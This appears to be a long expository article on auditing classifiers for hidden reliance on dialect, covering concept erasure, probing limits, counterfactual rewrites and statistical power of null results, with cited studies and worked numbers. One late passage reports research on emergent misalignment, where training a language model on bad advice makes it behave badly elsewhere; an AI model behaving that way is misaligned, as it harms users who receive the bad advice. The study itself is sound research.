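Each method's guarantee applies only to a representation that the developer has edited or built, so none of them certifies the classifier the company already has.

| Method | What it guarantees | Against whom | On which distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | No lower expected loss than a constant guess | Linear probes | The fitting data |
| TC-LEACE | The same, within each task label | Linear probes | The fitting data |
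| Kernelized erasure | Nothing proven, only measured accuracy | One kernel with fixed settings | The data tested |
| FARE | A limit on demographic parity distance, with 95% confidence | Every classifier that sees only the cell | The population sampled |
| Fair Normalizing Flows | A limit on accuracy at predicting the attribute | Every classifier that sees only the vector | The estimated distributions |

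The company could sort its classifier's existing vectors into 50 cells and certify the result. The certificate would apply to a new classifier that saw only the cell, but not to the current one, whose later layers read all 300 numbers.

LEACE is easier to add to a trained network. Belrose and colleagues applied it at every layer of several language models to remove part-of-speech information, a procedure they call concept scrubbing. They fitted the layers in order because an edit to one layer changes what the next layer receives. Scrubbing raised LLaMA 7B's average prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing random directions left it at 0.69. The increase may be smaller for an attribute that the model uses less.

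Scrubbing leaves every layer's input linearly guarded on the fitting data, but the layers are nonlinear and might still compute dialect from what remains. Scrubbing would also give the company a different model, so any proof about the scrubbed model would not apply to decisions the original had already made.

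## Decodability and reliance

The company wants to know whether its classifier would label posts differently if they were in the other dialect, but probes and erasure methods deal with what someone could read from a representation. Auditors often connect the two by assuming that a model cannot use what a probe cannot find. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) states this assumption: "If a probe gets random accuracy, the information cannot be used by the model".

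### What true independence rules out

The assumption is partly right. Suppose that everything affecting the output passes through one vector, and that this vector is statistically independent of dialect, meaning that any given vector is as likely for an AAE post as for an SAE post. Each output is then equally likely in both dialects, because the share of posts that get a certain output is the share whose vectors lead to it. This holds even if the output is partly random, as long as the randomness does not depend on dialect.

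If the vector is only nearly independent of dialect, so is the output, because by the data-processing inequality it cannot hold more information about dialect than the vector does. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) defines routing efficiency as the fraction of the vector's information that reaches the output, which is always between 0 and 1. If the vector holds at most 0.01 bits about dialect and the dialects are equally common, the shares of positive labels the model gives them can differ by at most about 12 percentage points.

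A failed probe rarely establishes these premises, because it usually tests only part of what reaches the output and cannot prove independence. Even if both premises hold, they only concern group averages, not how the model's output for an individual post would change if someone rewrote it in the other dialect.

### Routes around the probed vector

Most language models are transformers, which compute a vector for every word at every layer. Attention heads in later layers can copy information from one word's vector to another's. In the AAE phrase "she be working", for example, "be" marks a habitual action. The vector at "be" might carry this sign of dialect through nine layers before a head in the tenth copies it to the last word's vector. An auditor who probes the last word's vector after layer 6 would miss it, because no head has copied it there yet.

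She can avoid this by probing at a point that every route to the output passes through. The final vector is one such point. The full set of word vectors at one layer is another, but for a post of 30 words with 300 numbers each, the probe would need 9,000 inputs. Probing the 30 vectors separately is not enough, because a feature can be decodable from two words' vectors together but not from either one alone.

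Averaging the vectors makes the probe smaller but can delete the signal. Suppose one number in the vectors is +1 in the first half of every AAE post and −1 in the second half, and the reverse in SAE posts. The average is zero for both dialects, but a later layer with access to word positions can distinguish them.

Elazar and colleagues found that information hidden from linear probes at one layer can become readable again at later ones. They used repeated null-space projection to remove coarse parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from BERT's word vectors at one layer. They stopped when a linear classifier did at most one percentage point better than always guessing the most common category. Then they ran the rest of the network and trained new probes on the later layers. These probes scored only 5.72 to 12.69 points lower than without the removal when the treated layer was one of the first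 seven, and 16.57 to 46.39 points lower when it was a later one.

Information about parts of speech might have survived in a nonlinear form, or it could have come through the vectors of the markers that BERT places around a text, which the researchers had left untreated. In either case, a linear probe on the treated word vectors would have scored near its baseline even though later layers could still recover the parts of speech.

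### A random bit that masks the attribute

A probe can also fail even when it examines everything that reaches the output, because a model can rely on an attribute that is statistically independent of its output. Let the attribute *Z* be 0 or 1, and let *X* be a fair random bit independent of *Z*. The model outputs 1 exactly when *X* and *Z* differ.

| *X* | *Z* | Output | Output if *Z* is flipped |
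|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The output equals *X* when *Z* is 0 and the opposite of *X* when *Z* is 1, so in both cases it is 1 with probability 1/2. The output therefore has zero mutual information with *Z*, and no probe of any capacity can read *Z* from it, however many examples the auditor collects. But flipping *Z* while holding *X* fixed always flips the output.

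Only the combined bit remains here, whereas in the parity example the representation kept both bits and a small nonlinear probe could combine them. The sentiment classifier kept only the combined bit, since its final number depended on dialect and on whether a post mentioned sport, with sport as the masking bit.

An auditor who suspected that sport was involved could still find the dialect by separating posts that mention sport from those that don't. Within each group, the output identifies the dialect every time. The mutual information *I*(*Z*; output) is 0 bits, but the conditional mutual information *I*(*Z*; output | *X*) is 1 bit if the two dialects are equally common. But she would have to guess the right variable, and a real masking variable might be a mixture of topic, length and tone that nobody has labelled.

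A probe applied before the network combines the two bits would also detect the dialect, but it wouldn't show whether the network uses it. The text itself reveals dialect, so early layers will usually encode it either way.

### How likely the effects are to cancel

The masking is perfect only if *X* is 1 exactly half the time. If 60% of posts mention sport and the dialects are equally common, a probe on the output can identify the dialect with 60% accuracy. But a finite audit can miss the signal when the share of posts mentioning sport is close to half. The earlier audit with 1,000 held-out posts would usually miss this model's complete reliance on dialect if that share were between 47.6% and 52.4%.

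Ordinary training probably rarely produces such a balance for a spurious feature. The company's classifier would learn dialect because AAE posts in its training data are mostly negative, so dialect would tend to push all AAE posts towards a negative label. The labels it assigns would then correlate with dialect. For the effects to cancel, dialect would have to make some posts more likely to get a positive label and others less likely, by almost equal amounts overall. Researchers in causal inference often assume that such exact cancellations do not occur, and they call this assumption faithfulness.

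Cancellation is more plausible if training encourages it, for example if a developer penalises the network whenever AAE and SAE posts receive different shares of positive labels. The network could avoid the penalty by ignoring dialect, or by favouring AAE posts about sport and disfavouring other AAE posts. An adversary given only the label would not distinguish these solutions.

The task itself can also require a masked bit. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks on pairs of letter strings, where the correct answer was "entailed" if both strings began with the same letter, *a* or *b*. If the two letters are equally common, knowing the answer doesn't help predict the first string's initial letter, but changing that letter reverses the answer. They note that a small neural network can learn this rule. Networks can therefore compute masked bits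 when the task requires it, but it is much less clear how often they do so with a spurious feature.

Mehrafarin and Konstas got a near-null result with a linear probe, although steering still changed the model's answers. This is not necessarily a case of cancellation, because a more expressive probe might have found the difference.

### Information that a model carries but does not need

A successful probe does not show that a model relies on a property, either. Ravichander and colleagues showed this by training networks on data in which a property could not help with the task. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They selected 69,652 of 392,702 training pairs in which the main verbs of both sentences were in the past tense. Tense never varied in this subset, so it could not help a network choose between answers. They built a similar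 subset with only singular subjects and another with only singular objects, and trained comparison networks on random samples of the same sizes.

They then probed every network for the property on separate sentences in which it did vary. The table gives the probes' accuracies for one type of network, which reads a sentence in both directions and averages the resulting vectors. Always guessing the same answer would get 50%.

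| Property | Pretrained word vectors, property varied in training | Pretrained word vectors, property constant | Random word vectors, property varied in training | Random word vectors, property constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.93% | 82.79% | 63.75% | 63.07% |
| Subject number | 79.53% | 78.81% | 68.50% | 69.12% |
| Object number | 76.11% | 75.48% | 63.89% | 63.77% |

Holding a property constant barely changed how well the probes could decode it. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with, but the probes still scored above 50% when the networks started with random vectors.

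The automatic rules for tense matched an existing set of labels only 89.37% of the time, so some present-tense verbs may have remained in the selection. The letter-string experiment avoids this problem. The researchers inserted the letter *c* into half the strings at random. The letter had no bearing on the answer, but probes could still detect it well above chance. Smaller networks retained less of this irrelevant information.

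These experiments show that a network can encode a property that its training task did not require, but not that its output would stay the same if the property changed. A network trained only on past-tense sentences might behave unpredictably on present-tense ones.

Elazar and colleagues tested more directly whether BERT uses a property by removing it from the last layer and measuring how well the model could still predict words. Losing random information would harm any model, so they also removed an equal number of randomly chosen directions for comparison.

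| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Most common label | Word accuracy before | After removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 76.00% | 11.44% | 94.12% | 7.05% | 12.31% |
| Fine parts of speech | 89.50% | 13.22% | 94.12% | 12.31% | 56.47% |
| Coarse parts of speech | 92.34% | 31.76% | 94.12% | 61.92% | 89.65% |
| Named entities | 93.53% | 86.09% | 94.00% | 83.14% | 92.56% |
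| Start of a phrase | 85.12% | 59.25% | 94.00% | 94.21% | 93.75% |
| End of a phrase | 83.09% | 58.51% | 94.00% | 94.32% | 93.86% |

Probes identified the start of a phrase with 85.12% accuracy, but removing that information slightly improved word prediction. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and how much removing the property hurt word prediction was only about 0.09, although six properties are too few to show much about the relationship in general.

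The number of dimensions removed also varied greatly. For grammatical relations, the method deleted 738 of the vector's 768 dimensions, and random removal did almost as much harm. The comparison is more informative for coarse parts of speech, where targeted removal lowered accuracy by 32.2 percentage points and random removal by only 4.5.

Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, found a similar mismatch in four image classifiers. For each class of image, they divided the units in every layer into 16 equal-sized groups by average activity and by selectivity, meaning how much more strongly a unit responds to that class than to others. They trained a linear probe on each group, then switched the group off and counted how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking.

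Probes were most accurate on groups that responded especially strongly or especially weakly to the class. Switching off the weakly responding groups did not affect the network's ability to identify the class. Switching off groups that were both highly selective for the class and highly active did the most damage. In one layer of AlexNet, switching off such a group dropped the correct answer for "bookcase" by nearly 300 places in the network's ranking. In MobileNetV2, highly active groups mattered more generally, even though probe accuracy depended mainly on selectivity.

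Karim and colleagues (2026) found a case where the right answer could often be decoded from a language model's activations when its output was wrong. Their prompts assigned a word to each of two keys, with filler text after each assignment, and then asked for the first key's word. With 256 tokens of filler, Qwen2.5-3B answered correctly in 20.0% of 800 trials. In about 410 of the incorrect trials, its answer was another word from the list of about 50 candidates. A linear probe on the final layer recovered the correct word in 73.9% of these trials, compared with about 2% for random guessing.

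The correct word was therefore available but did not determine the answer. This information could still have influenced the output, for example by raising the word's score without making it the highest. The results also depended on distance, and the probe's accuracy fell to 39.0% with 512 tokens of filler. The task was synthetic, and the researchers do not claim that the same mechanism explains every failure on long documents.

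Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, suggests one reason why information that a probe can decode may not be usable for another purpose. A probe may need only one direction in the vector, but a method that compares whole vectors depends on every direction, and most of them may have nothing to do with the attribute. In a small transformer trained on modular addition, 15 measurements of the network helped predict how it would respond to a change in training, but they did not reliably help match it with networks from other training runs that would respond similarly. The measurements appeared to improve matching by 16.1%, but 30% of placebo tests did at least as well.

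Decodability and reliance are related, however. Belinkov cites a 2021 study by Lovering and colleagues in which models were more likely to make predictions consistent with properties that were easier to extract. If that pattern holds for dialect, a failed probe is some evidence against reliance, though it can't rule it out. Ravichander and colleagues similarly write that a negative result "can be more meaningful than a positive one".

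### When removing a feature changes nothing

An auditor who cannot infer reliance from a probe might remove the attribute from the model's representation and see whether the output changes. But this can also produce a misleading null result. Suppose two numbers in the vector each equal 1 for AAE posts and 0 for SAE posts, and the next layer gives a negative label if either number is 1. Setting only one of them to 0 doesn't change the label, because the other still triggers it. An auditor who tests them separately would conclude that neither matters, although setting both to 0 would change the labels of AAE posts.

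Checking every combination quickly becomes impractical, since a vector with 300 numbers has 44,850 pairs and 4,455,100 groups of three. Hayne and colleagues switched off whole groups of units, partly because removing one at a time usually has little effect. But they grouped similar units together, so two copies with different levels of activity could still have ended up in different groups.

When Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from BERT's early layers, later layers recovered much of it. A null result might therefore mean only that the model has another way to obtain the property, or that it had already used it. Removing phrase-boundary information from BERT's last layer made no difference, and Elazar and colleagues suggested that the model might have processed that information in earlier layers.

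The result also depended on the test inputs. In the main experiment, BERT's input included the word it had to predict, so it could often copy the answer. When the researchers hid that word, removing the end-of-phrase information lowered accuracy from 57.71% to 56.19%, while random removal lowered it to 57.27%. Middle layers mattered most for phrase boundaries in this setting.

Accuracy can stay the same even when many predictions change, because a removal may correct as many answers as it spoils. The auditor should therefore compare the outputs themselves. Elazar and colleagues measured the divergence between BERT's probabilities before and after each removal. When the word was not masked, removing information about phrase boundaries from the last layer caused a divergence of 0.01, the same as random removal. Offsetting changes are therefore unlikely to explain that null result.

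### Changing only the attribute in the input

The most direct test of reliance is to change the attribute in the input and run the whole model again. The auditor rewrites a post in the other dialect without changing its meaning, then compares the model's labels for the two versions. She doesn't need to know which layer carries dialect or in what form, because the rewrite changes all redundant copies together and leaves the model free to use any of them. The test also detects a masked bit, because the rewrite changes the dialect but not the masking variable.

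Suppose she tests 1,000 independently sampled pairs and no label changes. If the true rate of change were *p*, the probability of this result would be (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is 5% when *p* is about 0.3%. She can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 0.3%. For *n* pairs without a change, the upper limit is roughly 3/*n*. If five labels in 1,000 changed, the limit would be about 1.05%.

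This bound requires no assumption about the network's structure. It certifies limited reliance, but only for these edits and for posts from the same distribution. It does not prove the model never relies on dialect. A classifier that processes a million such posts a day could change up to about 3,000 labels and still satisfy the 0.3% limit. Those changes could also cluster in one rare kind of post, where dialect might alter every label.

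The pairs must also be independent. If the auditor produces 1,000 pairs by inserting ten names into each of 100 sentences, the ten versions of a sentence may give the same result. In the worst case, she has only 100 independent tests, and if she sees no changes, her upper limit is about 3%.

A rewrite that changes a text's meaning can alter the label for a legitimate reason, which was a concern in the audit of AAE tweets and their SAE translations. The label can also stay the same when a model relies heavily on dialect, if the rewrite keeps most of the original dialect. Replacing a few words, for example, would not test whether the model reacts to grammar. Some attributes are even harder to edit, such as the hospital an image came from, which may affect contrast, cropping and noise as well as a visible tag.

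The auditor should also decide whether to compare labels or scores. A rewrite might lower a post's positive score from 0.90 to 0.60 without changing its label. The 0.3% limit would still be correct for labels, but if the company used the scores, the limit would not cover changes like this one.

### Attributes that nobody thought to name

An auditor can edit an attribute only if she already suspects it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when the auditor does not suspect the attribute. They trained image classifiers to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, assess knee X-rays and identify dog breeds. In some training sets, they added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to images of one class, so that the feature predicted the class.

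To confirm that the models relied on the planted feature, they added it to images that a model had not assigned to the associated class and counted how often the prediction switched to that class. They called a model "spurious" if the prediction switched more than 85% of the time, and "normal" if it switched less than 10% of the time for all three features and every class. A "normal" model could therefore still rely somewhat on a planted feature.

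The researchers then tested three kinds of explanation. Feature attribution highlights the parts of an image that seem to affect a prediction. TCAV, a concept-based method, measures how a prediction responds to features the user has defined. Training-point ranking lists the training examples that most influenced a prediction.

When the tag was present and the researchers knew to look for it, attribution maps usually highlighted it. For bone age, the maps' average similarity to the correct explanation was 0.65 to 0.81, depending on the method. But maps from normal models also highlighted the tag, with scores of 0.46 to 0.61. Background blur was much harder to detect. TCAV detected reliance on tags and stripes when the researchers tested those concepts, but it did not detect reliance on blur.

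The researchers simulated an unknown tag by comparing attribution maps from spurious and normal models on images without the tag. For bone age, three attribution methods gave similarity scores of 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak similarity on the researchers' scale. The maps therefore differed somewhat, but an auditor with one suspect model has no matching normal model for comparison, and the maps would not show a tag that was missing from the image. For TCAV, a statistical test found no significant difference between the two models' scores on ordinary clinical concepts. The researchers interpreted this as high similarity, although a non-significant result alone does not establish that.

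They also asked 200 people to rate how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine-learning model. Only some participants knew about possible spurious features. The table gives the median ratings for the spurious model.

| Explanation shown | Participants not warned | Participants warned |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution (SmoothGrad) | 3 | 3 |
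| TCAV | 3 | 2 |
| Training-point ranking | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 |

Explanations made participants somewhat less favourable toward the model, but participants who had not been warned did not clearly reject it with any explanation method. Among those who had been warned, only the TCAV group clearly rejected it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some explanations may detect unknown spurious correlations.

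Probes have the same limitation. Belinkov points out that a researcher has to choose a property before training a probe, which limits studies to properties with labelled data. Michael, Botha and Tenney (2020), whom he cites, tried to avoid this by looking for clusters in representations, and found both familiar categories and some that common datasets do not label. An auditor can use such clusters to find new attributes to test, but still has to work out what the clusters mean and whether the model relies on them.

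A null result about dialect would not rule out a link between sentiment and the app people posted from. Someone at the company would have to suspect the app before probing for it or changing it in an input. Likewise, the engineer could test the X-ray classifier for reliance on age, sex and scanner type, find none, and approve a model that bases its diagnoses on a hospital tag.

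## Detection limits and the claims a failed detection supports

Once an auditor has named an attribute, she can estimate how strong its signal would have to be for her audit to probably detect it. If she reports that figure with a null result, readers can tell which signals the result makes unlikely and which the audit could easily have missed.

### The weakest signal an audit would find

An audit has a different power for each signal strength. Its detection limit is the weakest signal that it would find with a probability chosen in advance, often 80%. For a probe scored on *n* balanced held-out posts, with a 5% false-alarm rate, the limit in accuracy is roughly:

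50% + (1.645 + 0.842) × 50%/√*n*

The 1.645 sets the cut-off so that a guessing probe exceeds it 5% of the time. The 0.842 places the detection limit far enough above the cut-off that a probe whose true accuracy equals the limit exceeds the cut-off 80% of the time. The limit is 53.9% with 1,000 posts and 52.0% with 4,000, so halving the margin over 50% takes four times as many posts.

Labelling errors raise the detection limit. If one dialect label in ten is wrong at random, every probe's measured accuracy margin over 50% shrinks by a fifth. A probe would then have to identify the true dialect of 54.9% of posts, instead of 53.9%, for the audit to have 80% power.

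The auditor has to choose the signal strength before she sees the result. If she calculated power for the 51% accuracy she observed, she would get about 16%, but this would only restate her null result, because the calculation gives a power below 50% for any score below the cut-off.

This limit applies to the accuracy of a probe the auditor has already trained, and a trained probe usually misses part of the signal. A rough estimate of the loss assumes that the 300 numbers in the vector are independent and normally distributed, with the same spread in both dialects. If she trains on 20,000 posts, her probe will typically reach 53.9% only if an ideal linear probe could reach about 55.3%. If she trains on 2,000 posts, the ideal probe would have to reach about 58%.

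### When few texts carry the attribute

Some posts show their author's dialect, as "She be working" does, but many, such as "great game tonight", could be in either dialect. Hai and Li built a model of probing that accounts for this. In their model, a share α of the texts carry a marker of the attribute, and the rest are neutral. The vectors of marked texts form two normally distributed clusters with the same spread, one for each group. The separation *s* is the distance between the centres of these clusters in standard deviations. Neutral texts form a third cluster halfway between these two, whichever group their authors belong to.

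In this model, the best achievable AUC, or chance of correctly ranking a random pair of texts from the two groups, is:

AUC = α²Φ(*s*/√2) + 2α(1 − α)Φ(*s*/(2√2)) + (1 − α)²/2

Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*. The three terms cover the three kinds of pair: the average scores are *s* apart if both texts carry markers and *s*/2 apart if only one does, and the probe performs at chance if neither does. The √2 appears because both scores in a comparison vary.

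Hai and Li tested the formula on six language models (four sizes of GPT-2, plus BERT and Qwen2.5-7B) and four attributes (gender, race, religion and age). They used templates to write sentences with markers such as "man" and "woman", and neutral versions with words such as "person". They assigned group labels to the neutral versions at random. When every sentence carried a marker, the AUC was 1.000 for all 24 combinations of model and attribute. When only 30% of 300 sentences carried one, the AUC was between 0.67 and 0.73.

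The formula predicted a maximum of about 0.755 for each pair in the second test. Real probes scored 0.03 to 0.08 lower, which Hai and Li attribute to the limited number of sentences. Across a wider range of marked shares, the typical prediction error was 0.015.

The perfect scores are weak evidence of how strongly a model encodes an attribute. The estimated separations ranged from about 8 to 40, but the formula gives an AUC above 0.997 for any separation of at least 4 when every text is marked. An auditor who tests only on sentences like "He is a doctor" will therefore get nearly the same score for very different models, and she cannot assume that her probe would work as well on ordinary text.

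### One audit worked through

The table shows the highest AUC an auditor could achieve when trying to detect a separation of 2 in a collection where 10% of the texts carry markers.

| Pair of texts | Share of pairs | Chance of ranking the pair correctly | Contribution to AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both marked | 1% | 92.1% | 0.009 |
| One marked | 18% | 76.0% | 0.137 |
| Neither marked | 81% | 50% | 0.405 |
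| Total | 100% | | 0.551 |

She now has to compare 0.551 with what luck could produce. If the probe's scores have nothing to do with the labels, the AUC averages 0.5 and its variance is:

(*n*₊ + *n*₋ + 1)/(12 *n*₊ *n*₋)

Here *n*₊ and *n*₋ are the numbers of test texts in the two groups. With 300 texts, half in each group, the standard deviation is 0.033. For a 5% false-alarm rate, she must set the cut-off at about 0.555, just above the best AUC she can expect. Her power to detect this signal is therefore only about 45%. She needs about 790 test texts for 80% power and about 1,380 for 95%.

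Hai and Li also give a shortcut for weak signals:

*n* ≈ (2.05 × (*z*₁ + *z*₂)/(*s*α))²

For a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, *z*₁ is 1.645 and *z*₂ is 0.842. The shortcut gives about 650 texts here, which is too few because a separation of 2 is too large for the approximation. With 650 texts, the fuller calculation gives a power of about 73%.

The same calculation, run in reverse, gives the audit's detection limit. With 300 texts and a separation of 2, power reaches 80% once about 16% of the texts carry markers. If the share stays at 10%, the separation has to be about 4.2 to reach the same power. With fewer than about 230 texts at that share, no separation is large enough, because even a probe that detects every marker performs at chance on the 81% of pairs where neither text has one.

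All these figures assume an ideal probe. Hai and Li found that trained probes on synthetic data needed a marked share about 2 to 2.5 times the ideal threshold to detect the signal half the time. The number of texts needed grows roughly with the square of that factor, so if it applied to this audit, the auditor would need about 3,200 to 4,900 texts instead of 790.

More data may close this gap only slowly. At the rate observed in the experiments with language models, ten times as many texts would have reduced the difference between a probe's AUC on its training texts and on new texts by only about a fifth. With a stronger penalty on large weights, the same increase would have roughly halved the difference.

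### Choosing the inputs to a power calculation

The auditor can estimate the marked share by counting markers, but the separation is harder to estimate. Noise in the estimated centres makes them look farther apart than they are. Hai and Li tested this on 300 synthetic texts, each represented by 768 numbers, with a true separation of zero. The ordinary estimate was 3.24, while a method that compared estimates from separate halves of the data gave 0.50. An auditor who relied on the ordinary estimate would expect far more power than she had.

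Template sentences also exaggerate the separation. When a language model paraphrased them into more natural wording, the estimates fell by about half, and the one for gender in Qwen2.5-7B fell from 8.3 to 2.8. Basing the calculation on the smallest separation that would matter is safer than using one measured in template sentences.

The assumption that neutral texts carry no information about the feature also needs checking. Hai and Li labelled professions as male- or female-dominated and tested a gender probe on neutral sentences about them. The probe had trained only on marked sentences, yet it separated sentences about male-dominated professions from those about female-dominated ones with AUCs of 0.69 to 0.87. Posts without dialect markers might likewise carry information about dialect through their topic. The formula would then understate the available signal, and the auditor could not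 use the share of marked posts to measure how much dialect information her posts contain.

The variance formula applies to a fixed probe scored on separate test texts. To save data, auditors often use cross-validation, which splits the texts into parts and tests each part with a probe trained on the others. In Hai and Li's simulations with no signal, cross-validation raised the standard deviation of the AUC by 17% to 31%. They therefore multiply the standard deviation by 1.4, which nearly doubles the number of texts required. Repeating the split five times and treating the results as independent produced false-alarm rates of 22% to 37% instead of 5%.

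### When a richer probe helps

In Hai and Li's model, no probe of any kind can exceed the limit given by the formula. A text is more likely to belong to a group the further its linear score lies towards that group, so ranking texts by this score is optimal. If an audit is weak because few texts carry markers, the auditor needs more marked texts rather than a more powerful probe.

Two kinds of nonlinear probe, a kernel classifier and a neural network with one hidden layer, typically performed worse than linear probes across 72 settings, each with about 300 texts, on the six language models. The kernel classifier's AUC was typically 0.068 lower than the linear probe's, and the network's was 0.015 lower. The linear probes detected the attribute in 69 settings, the networks in 53 and the kernel classifiers in 46. The network's AUC exceeded the linear probe's by more than 0.005 in only four settings.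 Three of these were on BERT, where the linear probes had fallen furthest below the formula's maximum.

These results are compatible with those from Othello-GPT, where probes with a hidden layer read disc colour far better than linear ones. The formula assumes that the groups' clusters differ only in their centres, and Hai and Li's texts contained explicit markers that linear probes read easily. In the parity problem, the two groups have the same centre, so *s* is zero and the formula predicts an AUC of 0.5, even though a small network can read the attribute perfectly. An auditor can use the formula to plan a search for a shift between two clusters, but a signal that depends on combinations of numbers requires other probes and another power calculation.

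For audits that fit their model, Hai and Li recommend that the auditor fix the marked share and the smallest separation of interest before probing, then calculate how many test texts she needs. If she finds nothing with fewer texts than that, they recommend that she report the audit as "underpowered" rather than the model as "unbiased".

### Planting a signal

A power calculation depends on its assumptions, so an auditor should also plant signals and count how often her audit detects them. For dialect, she could add a small fixed vector to the representations of AAE posts and subtract it from those of SAE posts. She would repeat the whole audit, including training the probe, many times at each signal strength, lowering the strength until the detection rate fell to 80%. She needs many runs to estimate power precisely. Detecting the signal in 16 of 20 runs gives a 95% interval for power of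 about 56% to 94%, while detecting it in 160 of 200 gives an interval of about 74% to 85%.

Planted signals can show that an audit has become too cautious. In *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information*, Liang, Yue and colleagues (2026) studied image classifiers' routing signals, which record, for example, which internal components process an image. Researchers use these signals to predict whether a classifier's answer is correct. Liang and colleagues asked whether the signals add anything to the classifier's outputs, such as its confidence.

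The researchers first generated labels of "correct" and "incorrect" from the classifier's confidence alone, so that routing added nothing. Comparisons with a small neural probe still showed a benefit from routing in 308 of 600 tests. These false alarms arose because the software kept the version of the probe from the point in training when its accuracy was best, but the researchers scored its predicted probabilities. When they chose the version with the best probabilities, the false alarms disappeared.

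The repaired comparison had little power. The researchers planted a signal of about 0.005 nats, roughly the information in a guess that is right 55% of the time on balanced labels. The comparison missed it in all 20 runs in each of two settings. Twenty misses in a single setting are enough to put its power for a signal of this size below about 14%, with 95% confidence. It detected a signal twice as strong in at most one of 20 runs. A different test compared the real routing signals with reshuffled ones that kept their estimated relation to the outputs. This test found the weaker signal in 11 of 20 runs in one setting and 10 of 20 in the other. The data therefore contained enough evidence to detect the weaker signal about half the time, which the comparison failed to do.

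A signal already known to be present can serve the same purpose as a planted one. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, measured how far various directions in a language model's activations lay within a small "moral subspace" built from three directions that track moral content. As a check, the paper held out moral directions in turn and applied the same measurement to them. They should have scored high, but at the position just before the model's reply they scored only 0.40 to 0.47, below the 95th percentile of 0.557 for random directions with the same overall spread as the activations.

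A low score at that position therefore could not show that a direction was unrelated to moral content. The activations there vary along only about 15 effective dimensions, so even a random direction overlaps considerably with any three of them. Reblitz-Richardson recommends treating a measurement as invalid at any position where the known signal scores below the random baseline. Without this check, a researcher could have taken the low scores as evidence that there was no relationship.

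### From simulated signals to real models

A power curve shows how often an audit detects a planted signal at each signal strength. *Excess Separability*, the paper on detecting test questions in training data, measured one on activations from two simulators, one deliberately simple and one with several of the irregularities found in real networks. At a planted effect size of 1.5, the procedure detected the signal in 86% of runs with the first simulator and 78% with the second. At 3, it detected the signal every time, and below about 1 it detected the signal too rarely to be useful. According to the paper, nobody can yet convert these effect sizes into the number of times a model saw a question.

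Sensitivity also depended on which feature the analyst chose. The procedure uses this feature to estimate how separable two sets of texts are because of their surface features. When the paper replaced a well-chosen feature with a poor one, power fell from 82.5% to 45%, but the false-alarm rate stayed at or below 5%, so an auditor who checked only for false alarms would not have noticed the loss of power.

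The paper then tested the procedure on language models whose developers had deliberately inserted test questions into the training data, either 7 or 50 times. The procedure did not detect contamination in any of four tests. One test initially gave a *p*-value of 0.0075, which would normally count as a detection, but the calculation ignored random variation in the correction for surface features. The standard deviation of that variation was 1.30 to 1.56 times the one the test had allowed for. Including both sources of variation raised the *p*-value to 0.0745.

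If the two kinds of variation are independent, the total noise was about 1.6 to 1.9 times what the original test assumed. The simulations did not reveal this because their surface feature closely tracked the real difference between texts, which few features of real text would do. The power curve therefore probably overstates what the procedure can detect in real models. The failure on questions inserted 50 times also suggests that the procedure may miss features that are present, although nobody knows whether these models represent familiarity with a question in a form that a linear probe could find.

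A detection limit also has to be compared with the size of the signal in question. Truong's attempt to match small transformers across training runs gave a null result. To check whether the test was too insensitive, Truong added known amounts of linear signal to the 15 measurements of each network. The test reliably distinguished the added signal from the placebo only when the signal's strength reached 0.710 on the study's scale. The corresponding component of the real measurements was 0.092, about one-eighth of that.

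Truong takes this as evidence that the probe did not fail simply because it was insensitive, but only for linear signals at or above the detection limit. The control makes a signal of 0.710 unlikely. A real signal near 0.092 could still have gone undetected, and Truong makes no claim about signals that weak.

A planted control is most convincing when it has the property that the hypothesis predicts. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, studied why training a language model on bad advice in one area can make it behave badly in others. One possible explanation was that the loss is unusually flat along certain directions in the model's weights, so training can easily move the model along them. Nadaf fitted an exponent to the loss along each direction, where 2 means an ordinary minimum and higher numbers mean flatter ones. The suspected directions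 had an exponent of 2.001 and random ones 2.002. The method measured 4.00 for a planted direction with a true exponent of 4, so it could have detected flatness of that kind.

All these studies are recent preprints that other groups have had little time to check. Most cover a few models, and Nadaf's covers only one. Their numbers are best read as examples of how to measure an audit's sensitivity, because another probe on another model will have a different detection limit.

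Planting also tests the probe only on the kind of signal planted. An auditor could plant a parity signal as well as a linear one, but she cannot plant every form that a network might learn. Training copies of the classifier on data with different amounts of dialect skew would give more realistic test cases. Some copies might learn to ignore dialect, so she would need to confirm that each one uses it, for instance by testing it on posts rewritten in the other dialect.

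### Showing that a signal is below a margin

An ordinary significance test starts from the assumption that there is no signal. In an equivalence test, the auditor chooses a margin, the smallest signal that would matter, and starts from the assumption that the signal is at least that large. She can reject this assumption only if the data are precise enough.

If a probe scores 51% on 1,000 independent balanced posts, the standard error is √(0.51 × 0.49/1000), or about 1.6 percentage points. Adding 1.645 standard errors to the score gives a one-sided 95% upper confidence limit of about 53.6% for this trained probe's true accuracy on such posts. That is enough to conclude that its accuracy is below a margin of 55%, but not below a margin of 52%, even though the probe did not significantly beat guessing.

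The next table applies both tests to four invented results, with a margin of 52%.

| Posts | Measured accuracy | Significantly above 50%? | Upper limit | Conclusion about this probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 51% | No | 53.6% | Undecided |
| 10,000 | 50.2% | No | 51.0% | Any signal it reads is below the margin |
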